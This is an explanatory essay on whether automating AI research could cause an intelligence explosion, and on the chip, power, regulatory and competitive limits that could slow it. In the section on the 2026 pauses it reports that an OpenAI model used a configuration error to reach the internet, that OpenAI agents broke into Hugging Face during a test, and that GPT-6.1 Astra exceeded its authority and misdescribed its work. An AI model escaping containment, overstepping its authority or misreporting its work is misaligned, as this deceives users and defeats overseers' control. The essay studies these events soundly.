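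Once the second process is efficient, almost all the remaining gains are in the first, so the laboratory has a strong reason to move its researchers there. The model leaves this response out. The paper lists directed technical change and the choice of which research tasks to automate as subjects for later work.

An appendix gives an example of why the omission matters. Recent improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones, which suggests that better algorithms would be worth less if the supply of chips stopped growing. But laboratories may have developed such algorithms because they expected to have more chips each year. A shortage would give them a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. This is Hicks's idea that a scarce input encourages inventions that save it. Data from years of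 rapidly growing computing power may therefore be a poor guide to what a laboratory could do without that growth.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three quantities whose product has to exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
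2. The increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. There is almost no direct evidence on this.
3. The response of the index to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

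The actual productivity gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly nine times as productive.

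Even 9% is probably too high, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Applying the same method to these figures gives only 2 to 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The threshold could also be higher, because research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

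The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude's decisions were better in 50% of cases for models released in 2025 and in 64% for a model tested in April 2026. The authors conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own but could soon start to.

An experiment by METR suggests one reason for doubt. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This fits the idea that AI quickly finds the easy improvements and then gets stuck, though the agents' results come from a single run on one small problem.

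### Reasons to expect a strong loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but argues that newer systems are probably getting close. Its more dramatic estimates assume that AI can do all AI research.

One reason to expect rapid progress is that an AI company could run millions of automated researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI also uses this computing power to serve customers, so devoting all of it to research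 would mean giving up the sales that help to pay for it.

Another reason is the return to research effort, r. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, all above the threshold of 1. With average values from those areas, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, then after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast, and a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

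In two of the three areas, however, the range of plausible values for r extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may credit software with gains that came from having more chips. But they could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

The paper considers four obstacles:

- **Diminishing returns.** The estimates of r suggest that automation could overcome them.
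- **Computing power and data.** If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion. But researchers can already learn a good deal about large models from small ones. AI can also generate its own practice data in mathematics and programming, though this is harder in fields like biology.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** The paper relies here on the result of Davidson and colleagues that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. It admits that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.
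- **Work that takes time.** The largest training runs can last three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again, but nobody knows how far this can go.

These arguments make a strong loop plausible, but most of the evidence comes from models and research done by people. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is closer to current practice, although it depends on a few rough numbers.

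### Who pays for the chips?

A laboratory can use its own inventions, but it needs outside money to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop, in which growth pays for more research, can operate within a single company that spends its revenue on computing power and data. The loop can therefore operate without AI having much effect on the wider economy.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but they fund most of their spending with investors' money. Expected sales therefore matter more than current ones, much as drug companies respond to markets they expect to exist ten years later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its public offering until the following year. Investors can fund a laboratory's growth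 for years before customers pay enough to justify it. If they lost confidence, the laboratory might have to cut its research even if its algorithms were improving as fast as ever.

Growth in computing power has contributed more to AI progress than better algorithms have, if the paper's estimates are right. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, while the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over 40% of the combined growth. If training runs stopped growing, AI capabilities would at first improve less than half as fast, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because research requires chips too. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

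Few companies can supply the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. New chip factories take years to build, so more spending may raise chip prices before it increases supply.

Electricity is another constraint, though its size is hard to judge. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that developers of large projects have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of demand to the main Texas grid, where demand has peaked at a little over 90. The chair of the state's utility commission has said that much of the requested demand will never materialize. Developers often file requests for projects they may not build, and sometimes file several requests for one project.

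Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power. Kern cites a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid, and finds that the projects going ahead generally have both a power supply and a customer. Demand from paying customers therefore still affects which data centres developers build, even when a laboratory mainly wants the computing power for its own research.

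### What did the pauses of 2026 slow down?

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

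OpenAI stopped training its best models and using them in its own work for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This interrupted the feedback loop. On 1 October OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and its internal use of the models, this time without internet access. Eleven days is only about 3% of a year, but the lack of internet access may continue to slow some research.

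OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority and how it described its work to users. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Customers had to wait for a better model, but OpenAI could keep what it had learned from making the first one. The delay probably affected research only indirectly, through lost sales and the time staff spent fixing the problems.

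The Texas government restricted new data centres rather than AI models. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking grid connections and halted approvals until it was complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). On 21 September, he extended the halt to permits from the state's environmental regulator (Mondaq, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*).

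The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and SpaceX appears to have received the first permit, for a $24 billion project. The regulator explained that the grid operator had completed its audit, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But Kern writes that the operator had only finished gathering information on the projects' effects on communities, and that its reports were not due until 10 December.

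| Limit | What stopped | Effect on research | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, 11 days to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Slowed it directly | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in late September | Public release | Probably small | Customers waited nearly two months |
| Texas permit halt, 21 September to 16 November | Permits for new data centres | None visible yet | None visible yet |

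The Texas halt may have no visible effect for years, because it applied to data centres not yet built. Construction continued on projects that already had approval. At a large data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, six of eight buildings were ready by September, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November.

The halt may also have been weaker than it sounded. Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reports that some observers doubted from the start that the audits would do much to limit growth. Two campaign groups reported that within days of the September order, the regulator sent preliminary approvals to three gas-fired power projects meant for data centres. The governor's press secretary said the regulator had approved no permits.

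A longer halt could follow. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers agree on stricter rules. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opponents stopped at least 20 data-centre projects across America in the first three months of 2026. Many residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, so they can block a project without having a view on self-improving AI.

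### Is AI a normal technology?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect limits like these to keep AI's effects gradual. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is often the slowest stage. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

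Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has to learn some things from real use, which takes time when mistakes are dangerous. A driverless-car company cannot safely put a million untested cars on the road to gather data faster. It has to start with a few, show that they are safe and then expand.

These limits are much weaker inside an AI laboratory, where staff know the technology well, can change their working methods quickly and can often test new code without endangering anyone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This shows that adoption in a laboratory can take months instead of decades, although AI can write most of the code without making most of the discoveries.

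Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for broad capabilities than for narrow ones. Slow adoption elsewhere would still delay the laboratory's revenue, since customers who take ten years to reorganise their work will also take years to pay for much of what AI could do. But that constraint may come too late to matter if software progress can accelerate within two years on the chips that laboratories already have.

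People may also resist AI instead of merely adopting it slowly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts in which people gradually lose control of society to AI with little resistance, mainly those by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and co-authors. He argues that these forecasts include many feedback loops that speed up the loss of control but none that slow it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. He also criticises a model of self-improving AI that assumes no outside disruption except limited resources.

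Jedlička expects countries to follow different paths because their laws, institutions and earlier choices differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. For example, forecasts of runaway AI could cause enough fear that governments stop the research before any runaway begins.

Jedlička's historical examples show that resistance is common, but not that it usually succeeds. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but both kinds of machine continued to spread. However, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on how studios could use AI. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that workers and companies who depend on AI may organise to defend it. He does not estimate how likely any of these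 outcomes is.

The Texas halt is not a social singularity in his sense, because the main complaints were about water, power and noise. OpenAI's pause is a little closer, since the company stopped work over the danger of AI escaping its control. But OpenAI was responding to something that had already happened, and it resumed work within two weeks.

### Does competition weaken these limits?

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development, but it also describes them as competing fiercely for business customers. Countries face a similar problem. If Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition is right, countries that hold back may eventually have to copy those that do not.

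Competition would put even more pressure on a laboratory whose progress was accelerating. If AI research moved ten times as fast as it does today, a laboratory that paused for 11 days would lose as much progress as it now makes in nearly four months, so it would need a much better reason to stop.

But competition mainly weakens limits that companies or governments choose to impose. It does not create chips or electricity, and it makes laboratories more dependent on investors, because each must spend heavily to keep up. A developer can get around a ban in Texas by building in another state, but this becomes harder if voters in many places object. Competition for customers can also encourage caution, because businesses are unlikely to pay for an AI agent that exceeds its authority, which was one of the problems OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

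Rivals could also agree to slow down together, if each could check that the others were complying. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments prepare ways to verify such agreements and to pause particular kinds of research in data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors would also need to know what the computers inside were doing, because a laboratory could switch from serving customers to automated research without changing the building.

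The same paper warns that a country might threaten or attack a rival that seemed close to an intelligence explosion, for fear of falling permanently behind. Such a threat or attack could stop a laboratory even if investors, regulators and voters had been unable to slow it down.
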